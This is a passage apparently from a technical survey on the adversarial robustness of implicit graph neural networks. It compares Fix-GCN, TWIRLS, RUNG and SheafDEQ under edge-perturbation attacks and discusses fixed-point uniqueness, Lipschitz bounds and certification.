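The model is an ordinary graph network inspired by fixed-point iteration, so its results are not evidence about equilibrium models. With the chosen $s=0.2$, one application of $P$ multiplies the sharpest possible pattern ($\lambda=2$) by −0.6, whereas $\hat A$ multiplies it by −1. $P$ therefore weakens sharp differences, whether they come from false or genuine edges.

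The table shows accuracy in per cent when Metattack changed 25% of the edges before training. Mid-GCN is another defence based on a filter.

| Network | GCN, attacked | ProGNN, attacked | Mid-GCN, attacked | Fix-GCN, clean | Fix-GCN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.5 | 69.7 | 72.9 | 84.8 | 77.6 |
| Citeseer | 56.9 | 69.0 | 69.1 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
| Cora-ML | 48.8 | 50.5 | 67.2 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
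| Pubmed | 75.5 | 86.8 | 77.8 | 88.3 | 86.9 |
| GitHub | 72.7 | 72.6 | 80.4 | 81.4 | 82.8 |

Fix-GCN does best on all five datasets, though its lead over ProGNN on Pubmed is negligible. The attack did not work on GitHub, since Fix-GCN was more accurate after it than before.

Khan and colleagues also tested Fix-GCN against Nettack with one to five changes per target, randomly added edges, randomly flipped features, and an evasion attack that randomly links nodes of different classes and removes links within classes. Fix-GCN usually performed best, but Jaccard-GCN did better on Pubmed when Nettack made more changes per target.

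The paper describes no attack optimised against Fix-GCN itself. Building one should be easier than for SVD-GCN, because $P$ is a simple formula in $\hat A$ that PGD can differentiate directly. The filter also gives weight to a false neighbour regardless of its features. Some of the robustness may come from the term $X\widetilde W^{(\ell)}$, which feeds each node's own features into every layer. The experiments include neither a version without this term nor a perceptron, so the term's contribution is unknown.

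### When the edge weights depend on the state

A robust aggregation scheme such as TWIRLS or RUNG also approaches a stationary point if it runs for long enough. *Implicit vs Unfolded Graph Neural Networks* shows when implicit and unfolded networks agree. If $W$ is symmetric and small enough and $\phi$ never decreases, IGNN's fixed point is also the unique minimum of an objective with a squared penalty across edges. Because the penalty is squared, running such a layer to convergence does not reduce the influence of outliers.

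Robust schemes reduce it by recomputing each edge's weight from the current state, so the matrix in the iteration is no longer fixed and IGNN's condition does not apply. The paper proves that, for smooth enough penalties, TWIRLS approaches stationary points of its objective, and that the objective approaches its global minimum if the penalty is also a convex function of distance. This theorem does not cover the truncated penalty used in the paper's experiments, because that penalty has a jump in its slope, but a separate result still guarantees that the objective never rises.

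As with RUNG, a non-convex penalty can give several stationary states. Take a node with its own value $x$ and one neighbour fixed at 0, and minimise

$$(f-x)^2+\min(f^2,1).$$

For any $x$ between 1 and 2, both $f=x/2$ and $f=x$ are local minima. TWIRLS starts from the node's own value, so $x=0.99$ leads to 0.495, while $x=1.01$ puts the neighbour beyond the threshold and leads to 1.01. Because the output jumps at $x=1$, it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The robust scheme limits the damage from distant neighbours but loses IGNN's smooth dependence on features.

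Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026), in *Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion*, aim to combine state-dependent edges with a unique solution. Their network, SheafDEQ, transforms each neighbour's message with a matrix computed from the current states, then applies tanh and adds a constant $\beta>1$ to keep every value positive. They report a proof that repeating this update leads to a unique fixed point from any positive start, whatever the size or sign of the weights.

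The proof appears to need a further condition. With two linked nodes in identical states, suitable weights reduce the network to

$$a=\tanh(5(a-b))+3,\qquad b=\tanh(5(b-a))+3.$$

Both $a=b=3$ and $a=4$, $b=2$ solve these equations, the second to within rounding. Changing the constant 3 does not help, because it cancels in $a-b$. In the experiments, SheafDEQ kept its accuracy through 100 iterations and tolerated delayed messages between nodes, but the main tests included no adversarial changes.

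### Guarantees for features and for edges

With $\hat A$ and $\|W\|_2<1$, the Lipschitz argument for image models also applies to IGNN's features. A change in $U(X)$ moves the state by at most $1/(1-\|W\|_2)$ times the size of that change. This does not bound the effect of an edge attack, which can leave $U(X)$ unchanged. In the normalised example, paper 4's state moved by 12 although the features stayed the same.

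A bound for edges has to include the graph. If an attack replaces $\hat A$ by $\hat A'$, subtracting the two fixed-point equations gives

$$\|Z'-Z\|_F\le\frac{\|(\hat A'-\hat A)ZW\|_F}{1-\|W\|_2}.$$

The numerator measures how much the altered edges change one pass started from the original fixed point, so it depends on the states of the nodes those edges join. In the example, the bound is about 90, while the states moved by 13.3 in total Euclidean length. The bound covers only one known set of edge changes, so it is not a certificate.

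The certified vote over noisy graphs applies to implicit networks without such a bound, even if the solver has not converged, but useful predictions probably need convergence. With the noise setting described earlier for Cora-ML, each node has more than 500 links on average, and $\lambda(A)$ is at least this average. An IGNN that uses the raw adjacency matrix would therefore need extremely small weights to keep its guarantee on the noisy copies, while one that uses $\hat A$ would keep it automatically.
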